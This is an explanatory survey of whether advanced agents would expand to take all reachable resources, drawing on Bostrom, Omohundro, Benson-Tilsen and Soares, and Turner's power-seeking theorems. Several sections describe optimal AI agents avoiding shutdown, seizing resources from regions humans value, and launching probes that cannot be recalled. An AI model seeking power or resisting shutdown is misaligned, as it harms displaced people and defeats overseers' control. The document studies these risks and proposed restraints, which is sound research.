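# Expansionist and restrained agents: whether advanced agents would take all the resources they can reach, and what that would mean for the cosmos

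## What makes an agent expansionist or restrained?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that has goals and beliefs about the world, and does what it believes will best serve those goals. People are agents, and for many purposes companies and some computer programs are too. An expansionist agent keeps acquiring resources (matter, energy, space) for as long as it can get more without giving up too much. A restrained agent stops well short of what it could take.

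Expansionist and restrained agents differ little when their reach is small, since neither gets very far. Technology widens the difference. Von Neumann probes, for example, are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a machine able to build them could gradually colonize a large part of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there, by building and launching one that works. Resources would hardly limit such an agent, so how far it goes would depend mostly on its disposition. The same holds for humanity's descendants and for any civilization around another star.

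### Agents, goals and utility

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines artificial agents by their goals, their beliefs and how the two together produce behavior. An observer sees only the behavior, so *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying agents by whether they would act differently if their actions had different effects. A profit-maximizing firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat is a borderline case. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it fails the test on its own. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the paper counts the thermostat together with the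 process that created it as an agent.

Goals come in two kinds. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has an everyday example, in which an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables. She may simply like them, or she may eat them for the sake of her health, and then health is the end and the vegetables are the means. Resources are mostly like vegetables in the second case. An agent that piles up steel need not care about steel. (The thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, resources among them, goes by the name of instrumental convergence.)

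To say how an agent chooses when it is unsure what will happen, decision theorists give it a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, higher for the outcomes it prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the act makes each outcome:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which has a utility of 5. If she leaves it at home, she ends up either wet (0) or dry and free (10), for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Changing the utilities to 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free preserves her ranking of the three outcomes. But leaving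 the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so she should leave it.

So how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another matters, as well as how it ranks them. Two agents can both prefer a million paperclips to a hundred, and a hundred to none, but disagree about which gambles among these outcomes to take. Daniel Bernoulli made a similar point about money in 1738. He argued that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper could not, because each extra ducat is worth less to a person the more he already has.

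A maximizer is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Tarsney adopts this model and calls it a substantive assumption. The agent can rank outcomes in any way, and the model constrains only how it pursues its final goals. Some writers defend the model by arguing that training or competition would weed out all other agents, because those agents are open to sure losses, but Tarsney is skeptical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as still the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but discusses four standing challenges to it. Two of them, unbounded value and aversion to risk, bear directly on how much an agent would want to take. People often depart from the theory, and according to *General agents contain world models* (2025), current AI agents do not satisfy its axioms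 either. The maximizer is therefore an idealization, but it is useful because one can work out exactly what it would do.

### Three sources of restraint

Expansion and restraint are behaviors, and very different motives can produce either one. An agent that wants a galaxy full of paperclips and an agent that wants only to keep one garden safe forever might both launch probes. An agent may stop expanding early because of what it wants, how it makes decisions, or what its designers penalize.

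Some preferences can be fully satisfied. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that a diver whose equipment fails will fight for oxygen, but hardly anyone keeps a growing stockpile of it at home. It also warns that if even one of an agent's preferences can't be satisfied, the whole set can't be. This holds only if more resources would serve the unsatisfied preference, which is not true of every preference. *Task (AI goal)*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls the satisfiable kind of goal a task and defines it as one that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because it covers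 every paperclip anywhere, at any future time.

Other agents stop because of how they choose. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it, and people often do it. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, describes a man who is moving away and sells his house for a price he considers good, without trying to get the best price. He isn't worried that the house won't sell, and more money would still matter to him. In Slote's second example, someone at a desk, neither hungry nor full, leaves a free snack in the refrigerator although she would enjoy it. In a third, a fairy-tale hero with a single wish asks for enough to live on comfortably and declines when offered more. Slote holds that none of them need be irrational.

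The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that the hero may be afraid of giving offense, or of what great wealth would do to him. In that case he is still seeking what is best for himself, all things considered. Slote agreed that people sometimes have such motives but denied that they always must. If Pettit's reading fitted every case, each apparently moderate chooser would be a maximizer with a richer utility function, and its restraint would be explained entirely by what it wants rather than by how it chooses. Proposed designs for machines are closer to Slote's view, at least in form. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set level, and a quantilizer picks at random from the better part of a trusted range of actions.

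Designers can also leave an agent's goal unchanged and penalize side effects. An impact measure is a penalty on how far the agent's actions change the world, or its own power, relative to some baseline. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) gives the example of a machine that has to build a house for a homeless family. The machine should avoid tearing down the neighbors' houses for materials, even if no one has told it not to.

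The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2016), which announced that agenda, distinguishes the last two ideas. Mild optimization limits the resources a system puts into a decision, while an impact measure limits how much change it decides to cause. Arbital's *Mild optimization* shows why one without the other may not be enough, using a machine whose owner wants one car painted pink. With only an impact penalty, the machine might try so hard to reduce its side effects, down to the twentieth decimal place, that it finds whatever flaw the penalty contains. With only mildness, it might find a plan that takes little effort but still turns the galaxies into pink cars. With only a goal that one pink car would satisfy, it might go to enormous lengths to become more certain that the car is pink. The article proposes combining all three, in the hope that each reduces the burden on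 the others. This reasoning concerns idealized agents and identifies possible failures without estimating how likely they are.

### Weakness, laziness and obedience

An agent may also take little because it can take no more. Taylor et al. remarked in 2016 that many AI systems were mild because they lacked resources and capabilities, and that designers could rely on this less and less as the systems improved. Bostrom describes two other agents that stay small because of their circumstances, not because they are restrained. One lacks efficient technology for turning raw matter into something useful, so expansion isn't worth the resources it takes. The other arrives after its rivals have secured everything within reach. The way to test whether an agent is restrained is to make expansion easier, as Kenton and colleagues would widen the pipe, and see whether the agent then takes more.

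Bostrom later made a related distinction between two ways of controlling AI. As the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* summarizes it, capability control restricts what an AI can do, while motivation selection influences what it wants to do. Capability control works only as long as the restrictions hold. One form of motivation selection, which Bostrom calls domesticity, gives the AI goals that limit the range of things it wants to interfere with.

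A lazy agent dislikes effort, but an agent can take a lot of resources with little effort. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hand over all the work. The person would do almost nothing, yet would release a tireless agent into the world. They add in *It’s Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that a smarter and richer agent gets more done with the same effort, so the same degree of laziness limits its impact less as it gains intelligence and resources. They also predict that trained laziness would not survive in a superintelligence, but that is a forecast about training methods, and the point about delegation does not depend on it.

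Restraint differs from obedience, because a perfectly obedient agent will expand if its owner tells it to, while a restrained one might refuse. It also differs from asceticism. Slote's ascetic deliberately leaves himself unsatisfied, while his moderate person wants to have enough and takes it. AI companies have a commercial reason to make models less passive. According to *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, some models acted a bit lazy, and companies retrained them to push harder because harder tasks call for more initiative.

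An agent with a modest goal will not necessarily behave modestly. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it uses extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if the machine is a maximizer and nothing else it could do has a higher expected utility, it has no reason to stop checking or acquiring the means to check. A machine that had other uses for its time, or for which each check had some drawback, would eventually do something else.

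### One hundred paperclips

Suppose someone asks an agent for 100 paperclips, and the agent can think of four plans. A plan that fails yields no clips. A plan's footprint is how much it changes the world, scaled so that the smallest footprint is 1. All the numbers are invented to illustrate the logic and are not estimates of what real factories or probes could do.

| Plan | What the agent does | Clips if it works | Probability that it works | Footprint | Expected clips |
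|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WORKSHOP | makes the clips at a bench | 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 99 |
| FACTORY | builds a plant and runs it | 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 100 | 950,000 |
| GUARD | makes the clips, then seizes the surroundings to protect them | 100 | 0.999 | $10^{6}$ | 99.9 |
| PROBES | sends out self-copying probes that turn matter into clips | $10^{40}$ | 0.5 | $10^{30}$ | $5 \times 10^{39}$ |

The simplest agent is a maximizer whose utility equals the number of clips, so each clip adds as much as the one before. The last column shows its expected utility, and the agent picks PROBES.

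PROBES beats FACTORY by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{33}$, and the agent would keep preferring PROBES until its chance of success fell below roughly one in $10^{34}$. It does not matter to this agent that PROBES leaves the customer with nothing half the time. The utility function also ignores the footprint, so GUARD ranks above WORKSHOP because it produces nine tenths of a clip more on average, despite causing a million times the disturbance. The function does not include the number 100 either, although the customer mentioned it.

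Most people would want WORKSHOP, and designers could try to get it in several ways. They could let utility stop rising at 100 clips, but the agent might then choose GUARD for its slightly better chance of success. They could have the agent accept any plan that is good enough, but someone would still have to say which acceptable plan it will pick. The agent could instead draw at random from the plans a person might try, if there is a trustworthy list of such plans. Or the designers could penalize the agent for its footprint, which would require someone to set the size of the penalty and choose a baseline to measure the footprint against.

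Even if one of these works, the agent might stop choosing WORKSHOP once it could rewrite itself, or once it had a rival that had chosen PROBES. It is also unclear why the sky looks empty if even a few agents in the history of the universe chose PROBES, and whether a universe full of whatever such agents make would be better or worse than one they had left alone.

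## Why might an ordinary goal lead to cosmic expansion?

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that the problem extends far beyond agents that only count paperclips. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", including one to acquire resources, even if their goals look harmless. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word misleading, because most people file tax returns but nobody would call that a drive. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, gives the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it will form subgoals to get more of both.

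The argument about resources in Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence starts from the fact that an agent must act on the world to get whatever it wants, and acting takes matter, energy, space and time. Having more of these lets the agent carry out more plans and rules out none, because it can leave any surplus alone. Often, one of the new plans is at least a little better than the best plan it had before. A capable agent will notice this and go after the resources, unless getting them would hinder its goal more than having them would help.

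Bostrom thinks a machine would have reason to keep acquiring resources after it had enough computers to run its mind and perhaps some virtual reality, even if it lacked the desire for status that partly drives people to pile up possessions. With mature technology, it could use raw matter and energy to serve almost any goal, for example by thinking faster, running longer or keeping backups, and it could get more of both with very little effort. Even an agent that cared about only one planet could use the rest of the cosmos to calculate better ways of arranging that planet and to build defenses around it.

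### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put the argument into mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They cite AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Their model is about agents like this one, whose goals don't concern the Earth itself.

The model's universe consists of $n$ regions. At each time step, region $i$ is in some state $s_i$, and the agent chooses an action there. Which actions it can choose depends on the resources it has allocated to the region. An action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. A strategy is feasible if the agent has the resources for it at every step. The agent takes the feasible strategy whose final state has the highest utility, which is a sum over the regions:

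$$U(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i(s_i)$$

If $U_i$ is the same for every state of region $i$, the agent is indifferent to that region. If humans live there, one might hope, as the physicist Frank Tipler did, that resources are so abundant that a powerful machine would leave those humans alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show when an agent would take resources from a region even though it doesn't care what happens there. They call a plan within a region a cheap lunch if it replaces the resources it uses and produces new ones, as solar panels do when they return more energy than it took to make them. Let $u$ be the highest total value the agent can achieve in the other regions without taking anything from region $i$. Suppose that a cheap lunch in region $i$ would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere worth more than $u$, and that the agent can spare whatever the lunch needs at the start.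 Then every optimal strategy takes something from region $i$, because a strategy that takes nothing achieves at most $u$ elsewhere, and the agent loses nothing it values by changing region $i$. A mild preference about region $i$ does little to prevent this. If the agent values the region's best state $\Delta u_i$ more than its worst, it still interferes whenever the plan elsewhere is worth more than $u+\Delta u_i$.

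The theorem would hold even if the agent only put one solar panel in a desert. The idea that it would strip a whole region bare comes from the Bit Universe, a toy example in the same paper where each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many ones as possible, though a one may be worth more to it in some regions than in others.

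In a simple example, there are two regions of four bits each, and an agent must burn one bit for every bit it flips. Its favorite region starts as 0000, and it values each 1 there at 1. The humans' region starts as 1010. If the agent uses only its favorite region, it burns two bits to flip the other two and gets 2. If it is indifferent to the humans' region, it burns all four bits there to flip all four in its own and gets 4. If it instead values each 1 in the humans' region at 0.8, it spares the two 1s, because burning both would lose 1.6 and add only 1 in its favorite region. But it still burns the two 0s, so humans who liked their pattern as it was would lose it.

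This kind of agent leaves a region alone if taking the region's resources would use up more than they are worth elsewhere, or if the region is already the way the agent wants it and the agent cares enough to keep it so. Tipler's point about abundance establishes neither condition. An agent can use both the asteroids and the Earth, so it would still take the Earth's resources if they were worth the extra resources needed to take them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suspect that they are, since each square meter of land receives around $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and holds around $10^8$ joules in living matter. The agent would trade with humans only as long as it gained more from trade than from force.

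"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" describes its theorems as not difficult and says they will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing. Its agent is a perfect maximizer that knows the consequences of its actions and stands outside the world it acts on, and other agents appear only as things whose behavior it can predict. The result that the agent will seek resources depends mostly on the assumption that more resources would allow a better plan. The model does not establish how many goals satisfy that assumption, a question closer to what the later power-seeking theorems address.

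### From one more region to all of them

The model also does not specify how far apart the regions are. An agent that takes nearby resources need not fill the reachable universe, meaning all the galaxies that a probe leaving now could ever reach as space expands. It would expand that far only if its goal had no upper limit, or none that it reached early, and if it valued gains far away. Probes would also have to take few resources to build and launch, and the copies they made of themselves would have to keep pursuing the agent's goal across light-years.

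Bostrom's reply about the single planet is meant to show that even a ceiling would not stop an agent from expanding, because resources that take very little effort to acquire are worth having for a very small benefit. But the benefit also has to outweigh any risk that the probes harm the agent. Bostrom himself lists fear for its own stability among the reasons a superintelligence without rivals might decline to develop a technology. If expansion would improve the agent's prospects by one part in a trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance that the probes destroy everything it values would be reason enough to stay at home. An agent that values only the number of paperclips, and could multiply that number by $10^{30}$, would expand despite the same risk.

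Whether distant gains count also depends on the goal. The expansion of space is accelerating, so a traveller could reach some places but never return from them. Heyl, in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, calculated that a rocket could reach a galaxy now seen at a redshift of 1.7, but could come back only from galaxies out to 0.65. (Redshift, the stretching of light by cosmic expansion, is larger for more distant galaxies.) According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), if a civilization expanded at almost the speed of light, seven eighths of its final volume could never send a message home. These limits matter a great deal to an agent that wants a bigger library to consult, but not to one that wants paperclips to exist anywhere. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) concludes that if value requires contact, there is little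 to gain beyond the largest cluster of galaxies that a civilization can settle and that gravity will hold together.

Impatience might also hold an agent back. Bostrom argues that an agent that discounts future resources at a constant yearly rate would keep expanding anyway, because the discount reduces the value of the resources a later launch uses as well as the value of those it gains. He adds that this holds up to a constant factor. That factor depends on the delay between launch and arrival. At a discount rate of 1% a year, resources from a nearby star that arrive ten years after launch keep about 90% of their value, while resources from another galaxy that arrive a million years after launch keep about $10^{-4343}$ of theirs. An agent with that discount rate might expand from star to star but stop near the edge of its own galaxy.

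### What a launch would cost

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) make the most detailed case that probes would require few resources. They assume that humans will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and to automate any task people can perform. Nature's self-copying machines are small. An acorn can weigh a gram, and it builds a large solar-powered structure that produces more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 30 grams for a replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their upper limit is 500 tons, from a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

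A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun, would accelerate the probes, so they would need fuel only for stopping. That fuel makes up nearly all the mass of the heavier designs.

| Rocket for braking | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
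| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The last column is based on collectors that surround the Sun and turn a third of its output into usable energy, half of which goes into the probes' motion. To build the collectors, machines would start with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury, mine the planet and shoot the material into orbit, where it would become more collectors to power more mining. If it took five years to turn ore into a working collector, the planet would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. The details hardly matter as long as each round of collectors provides enough energy to build a larger one. With a 500-ton replicator, collecting the launch energy would take from about 900 to 11,000 years in the three cases, which is still very little on a cosmic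 scale.

On arrival, each replicator would build its own collectors and send probes to the stars of its new galaxy, reaching nearly all of them in two or three generations. Armstrong and Sandberg also calculate that civilizations in more than two and a half million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light.

They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. The number of probes one must launch for one to get through is

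$$R=e^{dA\rho}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the probe's cross-section and $\rho$ the density of dust grains large enough to destroy it. For the farthest galaxies at 99% of light speed, they get about 31 and round it up to 40. With ten times as much dust the formula gives more than 700 trillion, although the slower probes would still need only about a thousand at most. Braking is just as sensitive. To stop 30 grams from 99% of light speed with fission, a probe would have to start out heavier than Jupiter. There may also be dangers that the calculation leaves out. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that probes would face survival hazards as living species do, and might find it almost as hard to spread.

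The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an agent that delays can reach fewer of them. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore aim probes straight at their targets instead of letting them zigzag from galaxy to galaxy. They don't say how many galaxies would be lost with each year of delay, but by their figures, a probe at 99% of light speed can reach about 36 times as many galaxies as one at 50%. The astronomical waste argument is about what such losses would mean for the value of the future.

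An agent that needs only one galaxy can expand slowly. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) considers 10 kg probes that travel at 1% of light speed. Each carries about $4.5\times10^{13}$ joules of kinetic energy, which is as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometer of space near the Earth in about nine hours. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe has ten million times as much kinetic energy. Ivliev's probes would cross the nearest 100 light-years in about 10,000 years and the disk of the Galaxy in about ten million, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.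 Ivliev uses these estimates to help explain why the sky looks empty.

Such probes would not get far beyond the Galaxy's neighborhood. *A causal limit* gives the greatest distance a spacecraft can ever cover as the greatest distance light can cover, multiplied by the spacecraft's average speed as a fraction of light speed. At 1% of light speed, a spacecraft could reach a hundredth as far as light, so the volume within its reach would be a millionth as large. Filling one galaxy seems to take few resources even on cautious assumptions about speed, but filling the reachable universe would require the fast probes. The resources they need depend on the uncertain figures for dust and braking.

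### Copies that nobody can call back

Self-Aware Systems notes that an agent has a reason to make copies of itself and scatter them, since losing any one copy then matters less. It would still want to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies' commitment. An agent that launches probes toward other galaxies has to trust them for billions of years, mostly without being able to correct them. If their goals changed, they might well keep expanding, but the agent would gain nothing from it and might have created rivals. Doubts about the probes' loyalty are therefore a reason not to launch them, but would do little to stop a wave of probes already on its way.

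Armstrong and Sandberg's plan reduces the chance that goals will drift from one copy to the next by limiting the number of generations of copies. In the extreme case, at most two steps of colonization separate the original culture from any of its descendants. Goals could still drift within a single machine, which may have to run for a very long time in a place its designers never saw.

In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler, who had argued that self-copying probes were so economical that any advanced civilization would use them. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they answered that if the number of probes grew exponentially, a single one could convert the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of itself within two million years. They argued that any species able to build such a machine would see the danger and decide not to. Their estimate depends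 on how fast the probes copy themselves, and Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out that Sagan and Newman chose a much higher rate than Tipler had.

Tipler had already conceded that a probe might mutate, but he argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in safeguards. Wiley (2011) develops this reply in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, suggesting that a simple checksum might be enough to stop any faulty copy from ever functioning. He also points out that exploring the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one per star, whereas a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. But many people do, and the comparison covers only one galaxy. If the 4.13 billion galaxies within reach at 99% of light speed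 have 100 billion stars each, the number of replications is about $4\times10^{20}$, some 40,000 times the number of cell divisions in a human lifetime. At that scale, the project would be safe only if its engineering were far more reliable than biology.

Designers could also limit how often the machines copy themselves. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes error-correcting codes together with a cap on the number of generations, like the Hayflick limit on how many times a human cell can divide. A cap would not necessarily prevent expansion, because if every probe built about 4,600 others, three generations would be enough for 100 billion stars.

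Ivliev relies on slow replication that the civilization can audit, and on the civilization's authority to shut down each site. The low multiplication factor offers little protection by itself, because doubling or tripling each generation turns 10,000 sites into a billion in only 10 to 17 generations. An order to stop would take up to 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so the limit would have to be inside each probe and survive every copying.

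Hunting down a runaway line of probes might not work either. According to Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), Sagan and Newman suggested that some civilizations may have built machines that prey on self-copying probes. Wiley doubts that predators could stop an expanding wave, because the probes keep moving outward at full speed and a pursuer also has to stop and copy itself. He was arguing that well-behaved probes would survive mutant predators, but the same reasoning would apply to mutant probes pursued by machines sent to destroy them.

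Copying errors might also end the expansion, even if no one intervenes. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that when resources and lifespans are finite, the best design for a probe always lets errors build up from copy to copy until the probes break down. Each civilization would then have only a small sphere of probes around it, which would remove most of the danger and most of the reward. Fewer errors would build up in a plan with only two or three generations of probes, so Kowald's argument is stronger against long chains of short hops than against direct launches.

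An agent's goal affects how much the remaining danger should deter it. An agent that wants paperclips everywhere could accept a considerable risk of losing its home planet to runaway probes, because that planet is a tiny part of what it could gain. An agent that only wants to keep its home planet safe would, by sending out probes, risk everything it cares about for slightly better defenses.

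## Do the power-seeking theorems show that advanced agents will expand?

The model of a universe divided into regions does not show how many goals would give an agent a reason to take more resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) found a way to count them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They took a fixed environment, varied how rewards were assigned within it, and asked which actions would be best under most of those assignments. "Power" and "most" both have technical meanings in their theorems, and much of the later dispute is about how far those meanings are from the ordinary ones.

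### Counting reward functions

The environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the present state and the agent's action. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects for every time step it spends in that state. Each reward is multiplied by the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the agent cares about the far future almost as much as about the next step. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward on average.

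Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state $s$, they draw reward functions $R$ from some distribution $D$ and average how well an agent starting in $s$ could do under each:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get from $s$ onward. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

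Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left takes it to an end state, where it stays forever. Going right takes it to a junction that leads to three other end states, and it can choose any of them. The agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only the end states matter. If each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest, so going right is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. The left end state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

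Nobody knows what distribution an agent's rewards will come from, so Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and consider every version of it that can be made by swapping rewards between states. If the four end states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 versions. The 4 is on the left in six of them and on the right in 18. "Most" means that, whichever reward function one starts from, at least as many versions favor going right as going left. This counts versions, and a footnote in the paper acknowledges that people may be more likely to specify some than others. A designer who wants the agent to go left can choose one of the six versions with the 4 on the left.

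Designers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could otherwise end up in many different states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world that it can fully observe, and the clearest results about shutdown concern agents that maximize average reward.

### Agents that do not maximize

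In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the earlier result doesn't require an optimal agent. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For a maximizer, the settings are the utilities of the outcomes. If every setting that sends the agent left has $n$ rearrangements of its own that send it right, then at least $n$ times as many settings send it right as left. This also makes the earlier result proportional, so if going right leads to three times as many end states, at least three times as many settings send the agent right.

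Their example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and a maximizer survives in four of them. An agent that seeks the worst outcome also survives in four. An agent that merely chooses better outcomes more often than worse ones survives in four with high probability.

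Turner and Tadepalli also include a satisficer that accepts any outcome worth at least 3 and picks at random among those. If death is worth 0, which happens in two of the six cases, the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are acceptable, so it has an even chance of dying. Death is never more likely than survival, and over all six cases the satisficer survives two thirds of the time. But an agent that ignored utilities and picked one of the three outcomes at random would also survive two thirds of the time. The tendency to survive arises because there are two outcomes in which the agent survives and only one in which it dies, and it doesn't require any interest in power.

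The result covers only satisficers that treat all acceptable options alike. It doesn't cover a satisficer that does nothing whenever doing nothing is good enough, because such an agent favors one option for reasons other than its utility. The paper's result for quantilizers similarly assumes that the base distribution gives every option the same probability, although quantilizers are meant to draw from a distribution that people trust.

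Retargetability also requires competence. The player in the game Montezuma's Revenge has to escape a room full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, isn't good enough at exploring to get out, so changing its reward can't send it elsewhere. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms might find a sword there. If it stayed in the first room because a key was worth more than a sword, swapping the two rewards would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because people want systems they can direct to many tasks. They speculate that most reward settings would eventually train agents that seek power in the real world. But designers who can direct a system toward almost anything can also direct it toward a modest outcome, provided they know how to specify one.

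### Options and resources

Turner and colleagues prove results about options, but only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Keeping options open can also be a reason to leave things alone. They suggest that in a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because the agent would then have fewer options. An agent that hasn't decided what to do with a galaxy has a similar reason not to dismantle it. If it launches probes that nobody can call back, it can no longer choose to leave the universe untouched. But waiting also removes options, because some galaxies drift out of reach in the meantime. Applying the theorems to this choice requires first working out what each action would leave possible.

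An agent also has no reason to gain power that it doesn't need. Turner and colleagues give an example where an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one of 2/3. With evenly spread rewards, moving to the less powerful state is optimal two thirds of the time. The more powerful state gives access to three end states, but going through it is a detour on the way to two of them. An agent that wants one of those two would lose time by keeping the third available.

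The count also depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. In the fork example, splitting the left end state into nine would make 12 end states, and going left would be optimal for three quarters of reward functions instead of one quarter.

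Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If real agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because they would see that the dreams are much alike, counting states doesn't predict how they will treat a single shutdown state either. The objection shows that predicting what an agent will do requires knowing which differences between states it cares about, which is already information about its goals. It doesn't show that agents will accept shutdown.

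### Random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. He gives each way the world could turn out, including what Sia does, a number for how well it satisfies her desires. He draws these numbers independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. In any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

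Some biases appear when Sia has more than two acts to choose from or makes a series of choices. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that is certain to lead to one world is a single draw, while the expected utility of an act that could lead to either of two worlds with equal probability is the average of two draws, which varies only about 71% as much. The certain act is therefore more often the best of several, and also more often the worst. In many decisions, Sia is also biased toward keeping her present desires and making choices that let her make more choices later.

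Gallow does not find that Sia is more likely than not to acquire resources. If she only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, collecting resources would delay the delivery. New technology may have unpredictable results, so her bias against leaving things to chance could make her less likely to develop it. Even her bias toward options that give her more choices later doesn't guarantee that she will protect herself. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. If she commits to a plan in advance, she is much more likely to start by playing roulette, because most of the possible plans start that way.

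Critics have replied that Gallow's models leave out actions that put the agent in a better position for later, which are the ones the thesis of instrumental convergence is about. His result about even odds compares two complete plans, whereas the thesis concerns how plans begin. In the fork, the end state on the left is as likely to be better than any particular end state on the right as it is to be worse, but going right is still the best first move three times out of four. Similarly, nearly all the best plans might begin with building better tools, even if no particular plan of that kind is more likely than not to be better than a particular plan without tools.

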